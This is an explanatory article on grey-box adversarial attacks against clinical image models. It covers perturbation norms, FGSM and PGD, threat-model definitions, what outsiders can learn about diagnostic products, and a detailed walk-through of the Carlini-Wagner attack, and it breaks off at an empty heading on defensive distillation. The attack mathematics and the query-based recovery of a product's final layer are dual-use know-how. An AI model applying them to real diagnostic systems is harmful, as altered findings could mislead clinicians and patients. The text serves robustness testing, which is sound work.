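# Grey-box adversarial attacks such as Carlini and Wagner in clinical image models, and their use in robustness testing

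## What is an adversarial example, and where could one enter a clinical imaging system?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. A clinical image model takes an image, such as an X-ray, a CT slice or a photograph of the retina, and returns a finding. The alteration is usually a faint pattern over the image's pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after making such a pattern for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods for finding the pattern, which searches for the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong answer. They assumed complete access to the network. The same attack is called grey-box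 when the tester knows only part of the system.

### From pixels to a score

A grey-scale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A neural network passes the list through layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear function between them, and ends with one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A last function, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people then read as probabilities. Suppose a model separates "pneumothorax" (air trapped around a lung) from "no finding" and computes logits of 2 and 1. The softmax gives 73% and 27%. Only the gap between the logits matters: move it from +1 to −1 and the percentages change places. (Models that report several findings at once usually convert each logit separately, since a patient can have more than one disease.)

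A loss is a number that increases as a model's output gets worse, given the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is 0.31 when that probability is 73% and 1.31 when it is 27%. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each variable being changed. In training, engineers take the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjust them to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input image, which gives one slope per pixel. The sign of each slope shows whether brightening that pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss.

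Changes too faint to notice can alter a model's output because their effects add up across many pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a purely linear score, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the products. If every pixel changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 50,176. With m = 0.002 and ε = 0.02 (about five of the 256 grey levels in an 8-bit image), the score rises by 2.0, the same shift that reversed the pneumothorax answer above. If the direction of each change is random instead, the effects mostly cancel. The typical shift is then about 0.009, or 224 times smaller, if all the weights have the same size.

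Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are linear enough for the argument to carry over. As evidence, they showed that a one-step attack that assumes linearity made a multi-layer network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range, on images that are nearly pure black and white. A change of that size would be obvious on an X-ray. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also describes a different explanation that could hold alongside this one, in which models rely on patterns that do predict the label in the training data but that a slight change can overturn.

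### Definitions and measures

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition, in which an altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if the distance between them is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. This definition relies on the assumption that a small change leaves the true class unchanged. Medicine adds a difficulty because the true class may itself be in dispute. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that even specialist radiologists disagree on well-defined tasks.

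In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the model should output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. With two classes, each image has only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears. The direction of the error still matters, because changing "diseased" to "healthy" hides an illness, and the reverse raises a false alarm.

The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, and three norms are commonly used to measure its size. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. For example, four pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80 might change to 0.23, 0.50, 0.46 and 0.80. The first row below gives the three norms for this perturbation, and the other two rows show perturbations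 with the same L2 norm but a different spread across the pixels.

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, 0, −0.04, 0 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| +0.025, −0.025, +0.025, +0.025 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0, +0.05, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation that a test allows, and it can be interpreted only with a norm and a pixel scale. On a scale of 0 to 255, the 0.04 in the first row becomes 10.2. For the same change per pixel, the L2 norm also grows with the size of the image. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 0.02 gives an L2 norm of about 4.5. Carlini and Wagner use all three norms but decline to say which is best, and they note that none perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

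Attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose output becomes wrong, and it depends on which images are counted. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) divide by the correctly classified images for untargeted attacks and by all images for targeted ones. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an untargeted attack overturns 720 of those, their method gives a success rate of 80%. Counting all wrong outputs over the whole set, including the 100 that were wrong before the attack, gives 82%, and the gap would be much wider for a poor model. The rate also varies with the attack budget, ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends plotting accuracy under attack against the budget, since two attacks or two models that look alike at one value of ε can differ at the next.

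Medical papers also often report AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Three diseased and four healthy images make twelve pairs, so if the model ranks eleven of them correctly, the AUC is about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. An attack can push the AUC far below 0.5, because a directed perturbation can lower the scores of diseased cases below those of healthy ones, which reverses the ranking rather than randomizing it.

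### Two gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attacker computes the slope of the loss at each pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel with a non-zero slope by ε, the full L-infinity budget, in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear model with two classes, no other perturbation within that budget raises the loss more. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image changes, so one long step can overshoot.

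Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, α is the step length, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. With ε = 0.02, a pixel that started at 0.50 may range from 0.48 to 0.52, so if a step takes it to 0.523, the projection returns it to 0.52. Attackers often repeat the procedure from several random starting points inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone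 would do much better. They tested small images of digits and everyday objects, and they concede that isolated worse cases could exist.

Finlayson and colleagues applied PGD to medical image models for diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma, using 20 steps and a perturbation limit (ε) of 0.02. FGSM and PGD both keep the perturbation within a preset limit. Other attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

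### One image, from scanner to report

Most research attacks alter the list of numbers that represents the image just before it enters the network. Carlini and colleagues call this direct access to the model's input a common and often implicit assumption. In a hospital, the image has already passed through other steps by then, and an alteration made earlier has to survive more of them. This section uses a slice from a chest CT as its example.

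**Scanner.** The machine measures X-ray absorption from many angles and computes a slice in Hounsfield units (air is −1,000, water 0). An alteration at this stage would have to be physical and survive the patient's position and breathing, detector noise, and the reconstruction, which mixes measurements from all angles. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a technique called expectation over transformation that makes adversarial examples withstand changes of angle and viewpoint. Altering the slice after it becomes a file avoids most of these difficulties. Finlayson and colleagues add that standard positioning and exposure make medical images easier to attack than, for example, road signs that a car passes in changing light.

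**Archive.** The archive stores the slice as whole numbers, so rounding removes any change of less than half a unit. Some archives also compress images. Lossless compression preserves the stored numbers, but lossy compression such as JPEG discards fine detail, including faint pixel-by-pixel patterns. The 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues lists JPEG compression and coarser grey levels among proposed defences, with the warning that an attack designed around them can evade them. Routine compression may well spoil a perturbation that was not designed to survive it, but it is not a reliable defence.

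**Preprocessing.** Software then prepares the slice for the model. Intensity windowing picks a range of Hounsfield units and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, setting everything below the range to 0 and everything above it to 1. With a soft-tissue window from −160 to 240, air-filled lung turns completely black, so small changes there vanish. Inside that window, a perturbation budget of 0.02 corresponds to 8 Hounsfield units. In a lung window 1,500 units wide, it corresponds to 30. The software then resizes the slice. If it halves the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, a fine checkerboard of +0.02 and −0.02 averages out to zero, but a rise of 0.02 across all four pixels in a block passes through intact. Stronger filtering would remove more of the perturbation, but it can also erase details needed for a diagnosis. Dong and colleagues note in their medical survey that the regions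 that decide a diagnosis often occupy only a few pixels.

A perturbation added directly to the model's input does not have to withstand any earlier processing steps. It only has to push the score across the threshold at which the system raises a flag and, if the model combines many slices, outweigh the unaltered ones. Tests at this point show how the attack performs under the conditions most favourable to the attacker. Their results apply to an image altered in the archive only if the tester includes the rounding, compression, windowing and resizing in the experiment.

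**Report.** The radiologist sees the output as a flag, a score or a draft sentence, often beside the image. If the archived file was altered, the radiologist sees the altered image and can change the display window. A change of eight Hounsfield units covers 2% of the soft-tissue window but 8% of a window 100 units wide, where a pattern might begin to show. If the alteration came after the archive, the radiologist sees the clean image, and the only clue is a finding that does not match it.

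### Perturbations, edits and noise

Someone can also change a model's output by changing what the image shows. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) separates adversarial attacks, which aim to preserve the content of an image, from manipulations that remove or add signs of disease. A useful test is whether the change alters the correct answer. If someone erases a nodule from a CT slice, "no nodule" correctly describes the remaining pixels, so the model has made no error, and a radiologist reading the same file would also be misled. After an adversarial perturbation, a person can still find the nodule in the image.

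The norms do not reliably capture this distinction. Erasing a 30-pixel nodule by changing each pixel by 0.5 has an L2 norm of 2.7, while a faint pattern that changes every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 0.02 has a larger L2 norm, 4.5. The order reverses under the L-infinity norm, which is 0.5 for the erased nodule and 0.02 for the faint pattern. Bortsova and colleagues consider small bounded perturbations the more likely attack, partly because convincing edits are hard to make and partly because, they write, bounded noise is guaranteed to look realistic. The second reason holds only if the largest allowed change still looks small on the display the clinician uses.

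An adversarial perturbation differs from ordinary noise more in direction than in size. When Szegedy and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused none, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. A model's performance on grainy low-dose scans is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against a perturbation computed specifically for it.

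### Threat and measuring instrument

Someone might attack a working system to alter a diagnosis, for money or for some other reason. A tester can use the same attack, with permission and on a copy of the model, to find out how small a change can produce an error. Random trials are bad at this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a search directed towards it may find it quickly. If an attack finds a misclassified image at an L2 distance of 0.5, the nearest adversarial example is at most that far away. If the attack finds nothing, a better search might still find one.

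## What does grey-box access mean, and what can an outsider learn about a diagnostic model?

"Grey-box" describes how much the tester knows about the model, not a variant of Carlini and Wagner's algorithm. How well an attack can search depends on that knowledge. Carlini and Wagner called complete access to the architecture and parameters a "conservative and realistic" assumption, because someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still train a substitute network and attack that.

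*Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* provides a good example of a grey-box attack. The defence is a classifier with several channels, each of which scrambles a frequency representation of the image with a secret key. The researchers ran the standard Carlini-Wagner attack on a single-channel model, where they had all the gradients they needed, and then fed the altered images to the multi-channel one. The test was grey-box only because the attacker lacked the keys.

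### Three meanings of grey-box

Suppose a manufacturer sells a pneumothorax classifier with a filter in front of it to remove adversarial perturbations from the X-ray. Research papers use "grey-box" to describe at least three kinds of tester of such a system.

In one usage, grey-box access means that the tester lacks the classifier's weights. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or who has similar training data but not the exact weights. Papers disagree about which of the two the attacker has. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli typically assume that the attacker knows the kind of learning algorithm but not the training data. The attacker collects similar data, may label it with the target's outputs, and trains a surrogate model. A comparison table in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological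 Computing* (2021), a review that covers systems such as brain-computer interfaces, instead lists the training data as known and the architecture as unknown. For the pneumothorax classifier, a tester of the first kind would know that it is a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network), while a tester of the second kind would have the X-rays it was trained on.

In other papers, the tester has the whole classifier, including its weights, but knows nothing about the filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, defines grey-box this way, as does *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018), which proposes a defence. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020) adopt the same setting in *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* and call it strong because the tester has the network's parameters. This is true for the classifier, but the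 attack is weak against the filter because the tester does nothing to counter the filter.

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, also hand over the classifier, but their grey-box attacker knows about the defence too. MagNet passes each image through autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. It rejects images that look too unlike normal ones and classifies the reproduction instead of the original. The attacker knows the structure of these autoencoders, their training set and even the number of training epochs, and lacks only their final parameters. Training starts from random values, so the same recipe gives different parameters each time, and MagNet picks one autoencoder at random from a collection. (In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated it by training a collection of their own.)

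These meanings overlap. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Attention and Adversarial Logit Pairing* uses nearly the same wording as the MagNet setting, in which the attacker knows the original network and the defence algorithm but not the defence's parameters. But the paper's defence is a way of training the classifier, so the hidden parameters are the classifier's own weights. Li and colleagues also found definitions that mix the conditions. In one, by Taran and colleagues, the attacker knows the architecture, the data and the label for each input, but neither the weights nor the defence. In another, by Zheng and Hong, the attacker knows the architecture and the defence strategy, but not the parameters of either.

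### Zero, limited and perfect knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, avoid part of the problem by asking only what the attacker knows about the defence. They tested ten detectors, which are programs that try to flag adversarial examples, against three adversaries:

- The zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. This is the tester who does not suspect the filter.
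- The limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of detector and the training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This is close to the MagNet setting, although Meng and Chen are more generous and include the defence's training set.
- The perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters, which makes the test white-box.

None of these three adversaries exactly matches a tester who lacks the classifier's weights, because all three normally have the classifier. However, if one network both classifies and detects, the limited-knowledge adversary has to train a substitute in the same way as the original, on separate data of similar size and quality. That adversary is in much the same position as a tester who has the architecture but not the weights.

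The three adversaries also suggest an order for testing. If the zero-knowledge attack works, an attacker who knows more can reuse it. If the perfect-knowledge attack fails, Carlini and Wagner reason, an attacker with less information will fail too. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. The reasoning about failure holds only if the perfect-knowledge attack was competent, because a badly designed attack can fail even when the attacker knows every parameter.

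Labels such as "black-box" are less helpful than a list of what the attacker knows, because papers define them differently. Carlini and Wagner call their limited-knowledge test a "black-box attack", even where the attacker has the full classifier. Meng and Chen use "blackbox" for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but not the defence's parameters, which other papers would call grey-box. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who can only query the classifier, while Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge adversary has the full classifier.

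Medical papers also use these terms inconsistently. *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* uses "black-box" for an attack in which the attacker knows neither the model's architecture nor its parameters. The researchers build a surrogate model for the same diagnostic task, run white-box attacks on it and transfer the resulting images to the target model. Biggio and Roli's scheme can class an attack through a surrogate as limited-knowledge, and therefore grey-box, even when the attacker doesn't know the target's learning algorithm. Dong and colleagues use four categories in their medical survey: white-box, semi-white-box (their synonym for grey-box), black-box and "no-box", a more restricted form of black-box.

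Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows an image classifier's task, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of images it was trained on. For a chest X-ray product, that is enough to start collecting data for a surrogate model.

### Access, item by item

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, recommends that papers on black-box attacks specify exactly how much access they allow, because many of them actually allow grey-box access, in differing amounts. The current NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats grey-box access as a range between full and minimal knowledge. For example, an attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the model and its parameters but not the training data. The second attacker has everything important for a Carlini-Wagner attack,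 because the attack relies on the trained network's gradients, which can be computed without any training images.

NIST refers to Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, for a way to divide up the range. FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. For the CT slice from the previous section, these mean whether the tester knows how the software windows and resizes the slice, whether the tester knows the type of network and how the manufacturer trained it, which training scans the tester has, and which parts of the image the tester can change. The last concerns control rather than knowledge, and papers that sort attacks only by box colour tend to leave it out. Suciu and colleagues argue that most earlier work limited the attacker on one dimension at a time, which can make an attack look stronger than it would be for someone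 limited on several at once.

A single paper can define several kinds of grey-box attacker. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) tests a defence that compresses images at random JPEG qualities and takes a vote among four networks. Besides a white-box attacker, it defines three grey-box attackers: one with the weights of some of the four networks, one with the architecture and the defence's settings but no weights, and one with only the architecture. The paper lists what each attacker has, and the table below does the same for a clinical image model. "Varies" marks an item that the definitions leave open, so a test report has to state it.

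| Item | White-box | Grey-box: weights unknown | Grey-box: defence unsuspected | Grey-box: defence parameters unknown | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Known | Usually known | Known | Known | Unknown |
| Pretrained starting weights | Known | Varies; known if the developer used an open model | Not needed | Not needed | Unknown |
| Training data | Known | Varies: exact, similar or none | Varies; not needed | Varies; known in MagNet | Unknown, though the task gives clues |
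| Final weights | Known | Unknown | Known | Known for the classifier | Unknown |
| Preprocessing | Known | Usually known | Known, except any step that serves as the defence | Known, except the defence's parameters | Unknown |
| Defence | Known in full | Varies | Unsuspected | Type and training known, parameters unknown | Unknown |
| Output scores | Tester can compute them | Only through queries | Computable without the defence | Computable without the defence | Label or score through queries, or nothing |
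| Number of queries | Unlimited on the tester's copy | Varies | Unlimited on the classifier alone | Unlimited on the classifier alone | Varies; zero in the strictest definitions |

The starting weights and training data are marked "not needed" because a tester who has the final weights can compute the gradient without them. If the final weights are missing, the starting weights and training data are the best materials for building a surrogate.

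A product that displays "pneumothorax: 73%" shows how close an image is to the decision threshold. If the score drops to 71% after a small change to the image, the tester can see that the change went in the right direction. When a product shows only a flag, the tester can't see any progress until the flag changes. Some definitions of black-box access allow thousands of queries and others allow none, so two attacks with the same label can have very different chances of success.

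### What is public about a diagnostic model

Developers of commercial products usually keep the final weights secret, but an outsider can usually find several other items in the table. Developers often publish papers describing an early version of a model, including its architecture, image size and training procedure. The product may have changed since, so these details are only a good guess at the current system.

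The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also publishes summaries of most devices that it clears through its 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A summary typically gives the intended use, some of the input requirements and the main test results, such as sensitivity and specificity. It often describes the algorithm only in general terms, for example as deep learning. An outsider can therefore learn which images the device accepts and roughly how accurate it is, but seldom the architecture and almost never the weights.

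Training images are easier to approximate. Researchers can obtain 112,120 labelled frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health's ChestX-ray14 dataset and 224,316 labelled chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert. A manufacturer may have trained on private scans instead, but the attacker in NIST's grey-box examples needs only data from the same distribution as the training data. Public X-rays match best when the product reads the same kind of image from similar scanners and patients. They match less well when, for example, the product was trained on one hospital group's portable X-rays.

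Developers disclose the most when they release open-weight medical foundation models, large general-purpose models that anyone who accepts the licence can download and adapt. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, which handles medical images and text, and MedSigLIP, an image encoder with about 400 million parameters. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that a later layer can use for a diagnosis. Google's documentation for MedSigLIP covers the architecture, the 448 by 448 pixel input and the kinds of medical image used in training. Google offers these models as starting points for developers rather than as finished diagnostic products. A tester has white-box access to MedSigLIP itself, but has only some of the items in the table for a diagnostic product built on it.

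### Why fine-tuning leaves outsiders with partial knowledge

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on new data for a narrower task. In the simplest arrangement, a developer freezes the open encoder, so that its weights stay as published, and trains only a small final layer. For a model with one finding, the score is

$$s(x) = w \cdot g(x) + b$$

where g(x) is the list of features from the encoder, w is the final layer's list of weights and b is a constant. If the encoder produces 1,000 features, the developer has trained 1,001 numbers. The other 400 million or so are public.

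An attack needs the gradient of the score with respect to the image. By the chain rule, this is

$$\nabla_x s(x) = J_g(x)^{\top} w$$

where J_g(x) is a table of slopes that shows how each feature responds to each pixel. An outsider can compute J_g exactly from the open encoder. Only w is missing, and the outsider can train a substitute, w′, on public images of the same disease. How well the substitute serves depends on the angle between the two lists of weights. If the outsider shifts the features by a fixed distance along w′, the true score moves by the cosine of that angle times the most it could have moved. With a cosine of 0.5, the outsider gets half the effect without having seen the product's own weights.

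An outsider can work out the rest by querying the product. Each exact score gives one linear equation in w and b, so 1,001 suitably varied images would be enough to solve for both. If the product rounds scores to whole percentages, the solution is approximate, and a yes-or-no flag gives much less information per query. This is one reason for a test plan to record the form of the output as well as the number of queries.

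Many developers let the encoder's weights change during fine-tuning, so the public copy no longer matches theirs, though it may still be similar. Cornelius and colleagues measured how similar the networks in SHIELD were by taking the cosine between their weights, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Networks retrained from one pretrained ResNet-50 had an average cosine of 0.64 with each other, against 0.42 for networks trained from scratch. This suggests that retraining preserves much of the common starting point. However, these networks classified everyday photographs, and similar weights do not guarantee that an attack will transfer.

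The outsider also has to know or guess which open model the developer started from. *SoK* (2024), a security analysis of models that combine images and text, counts knowledge of a shared encoder as grey-box access because some modules are common to many systems or publicly known. NIST warns that growing reliance on pretrained models, used directly or fine-tuned, increases vulnerability to attacks on a system's components. If dozens of hospital products share one encoder, a tester who studies it learns something about all of them, even those whose manufacturers have published nothing.

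## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack work?

Carlini and Wagner turn the search for the smallest perturbation into a problem that a gradient-based optimiser can solve. The tester needs a network whose gradients can be computed. In a grey-box test, this may be a surrogate model or the classifier without its defence.

### The L2 attack, step by step

Take an image x with n pixels and a wrong class t, which the tester chooses. C(x) is the class that the network outputs. The tester wants the perturbation δ that solves

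$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta)=t \text{ and } x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The condition on the class is the difficult one. An optimiser follows slopes, and the output class has none: it stays the same under almost every small change and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function that changes gradually:

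$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

Here x′ is the altered image and Z_i is the logit of class i. The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than the target t. If a skin-lesion model computes logits of 3 for malignant, 1 for benign and −2 for artefact, and the target is benign, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. The gap becomes negative once benign has the highest logit.

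The confidence parameter, κ, sets how far the logit of the target class t must exceed the highest other logit. The value of f falls until t leads by κ and then stays at −κ, so a larger lead doesn't reduce f further. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used in their main experiments, the search ends at the decision boundary. A larger κ produces a more confident error that is more likely to transfer to another model, but it requires a larger perturbation.

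The next step merges the class condition and the distance into one sum:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The constant c weights the logit term f against the distance term. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the class never changes. If c is too large, the first steps go in the direction that reduces f fastest, almost regardless of distance.

Pixels still have to stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, where a pixel that has overshot the limit has zero slope and cannot return. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as

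$$x'_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

and search over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every real number w gives a valid pixel: 0 gives 0.5, 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. This has a side effect on medical images. The slope of the pixel with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), so a nearly black pixel at 0.001 moves about 250 times more slowly than a mid-grey one. Much of a windowed CT slice can be nearly black.

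The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of past slopes and uses them to adapt the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer. Since gradient descent can get stuck, the tester can restart it from random points near the original image.

An outer loop searches for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. It raises c after a failure, lowers it after a success, and keeps the successful image closest to the original. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a result within 5% of the best that any c could give, and in 98% of cases the result was within 30%.

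Finally, the tester rounds the pixels to values that a file can store. On an 8-bit scale, the tester multiplies each value by 255 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Rounding can push an image back over the boundary. If it does, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel at a time until the model predicts the wrong class again, and they report that this repair never failed.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear model with two classes gives "malignant" a logit 2 higher than the other class, and the gradient of this gap with respect to the image has length 5. Moving the image a distance d directly against the gradient lowers the gap by 5d. No other direction lowers it faster, so the attack only has to find d.

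| Step | κ = 0 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap the image must reach | 2 − 5d = 0 | 2 − 5d = −3 |
| Smallest perturbation | d = 2/5 = 0.4 | d = 5/5 = 1.0 |
| Sum to minimise, up to that point | d² + c(2 − 5d) | d² + c(2 − 5d) |
| Slope of the sum set to zero | 2d − 5c = 0, so c = 2d/5 | 2d − 5c = 0, so c = 2d/5 |
| Smallest c that works | 2 × 0.4/5 = 0.16 | 2 × 1.0/5 = 0.4 |

With κ = 0 and c = 0.1, the sum is smallest at d = 0.25. The gap there is still 0.75 in favour of malignant, so the outer loop raises c. With c = 1, the minimum is at d = 0.4. Raising c further doesn't move it, because f stops falling there, so an oversized c does no harm in a linear model. In a deep network, where the slopes change as the image changes, an oversized c can lead the search to a worse solution.

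Even in this simple case, rounding pixel values can undo the attack. Suppose the image has 224 by 224 pixels, all with slopes of equal size. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.4 changes each pixel by 0.4/224, or 0.0018, which is less than half a grey level on an 8-bit scale (0.0020). Rounding therefore restores the original image exactly, and the error disappears. To bring the error back, the tester would have to change about 22,850 of the 50,176 pixels by a full grey level, which would raise the norm to 0.59. The perturbation for κ = 3 changes each pixel by 0.0045, which rounds to one grey level. Rounding reduces its norm from 1.0 to 0.88, and the benign class still leads by 2.4 logits.

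### Why logits work better than cross-entropy

When the attack works by closing the gap between logits, one value of c can balance distance against progress throughout, because each unit of gap closed counts equally. An attacker could instead raise the cross-entropy loss of the correct class. With two classes, the slope of that loss with respect to the gap is one minus the probability of the correct class. The slope is 0.000045 when the correct class leads by 10 logits and 0.5 at the boundary, about 11,000 times steeper. A c large enough to start changing the image is then far too large near the boundary.

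Real networks behave similarly. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. They report that the average slope of their cross-entropy objective is about one millionth near the original and one half at the nearest adversarial example. This description fits best when the loss is computed for the correct class. Cross-entropy for the target class starts steep, but it keeps falling after the network predicts that class, so part of the perturbation can go into raising confidence more than the attack needs.

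Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the objective function f on handwritten digits with random target classes. The logit gap and cross-entropy both succeeded on every image, but cross-entropy needed perturbations about a quarter larger, with a mean L2 norm of 4.35 compared with 3.47. Three other versions based on probabilities failed on 45% to 56% of images, although Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven.

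### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 norm counts changed pixels and has no useful slope, so the L0 version removes pixels from the attack one at a time. It first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change, then estimates how much each pixel helped lower f by multiplying the pixel's change by the slope of f with respect to that pixel. It resets the pixel that helped least to its original value, freezes it there, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest, repeating until the L2 attack fails. Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves most of the computation. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,000 classes, the untargeted attack changed an average of 48 out of 89,401 pixels. However, individual pixels can change a lot, and the altered digits in the same experiments were visibly speckled.

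The L-infinity norm has a nonzero gradient only for the pixel that has changed most, so minimising it directly makes the search oscillate, reducing one large change while another grows. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a limit τ, the sum of max(|δ_i| − τ, 0) over all pixels. The limit starts at 1, and the search lowers it by 10% each time all the changes fit below it. On ImageNet, the untargeted attack needed an average L-infinity change of 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, about one grey level, and FGSM matched that figure. With random target classes, however, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images, while the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on all of them with an average change of 0.006.

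### The original results and the cost

These results are about ten years old, and later attacks have improved on them. The main L2 rival at the time was DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack had a mean L2 norm of 0.32, against 0.91 for DeepFool, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Each photograph contains 268,203 colour values, so a norm of 0.32 is enough to change about 6,700 of them, or 2.5%, by one grey level. The targeted attack had a mean norm of 0.96 for random target classes and 2.22 for the hardest ones. These norms do not apply to a chest X-ray model with a different image size and number of classes.

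The search for c took 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps, or 200,000 steps per image. The PGD attack that Finlayson and colleagues ran on medical models took 20 steps. Adam usually came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps, so most of the steps in the Carlini-Wagner attack were a precaution. Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

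Later minimum-norm attacks avoid searching for c. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes one called DDN, which looks for an error within a given L2 limit and then keeps tightening the limit. The paper's own attack, FMN, extends the idea to other norms.

The result also depends on the software used. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with the same cap on how often each could run the network or compute a gradient. Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave significantly different results, and the researchers found five programming errors. Many implementations also return the last image they reached instead of the best one. A reported Carlini-Wagner distance is therefore hard to interpret without the software version, the number of search rounds and the number of steps.

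### Defensive distillation and gradient masking

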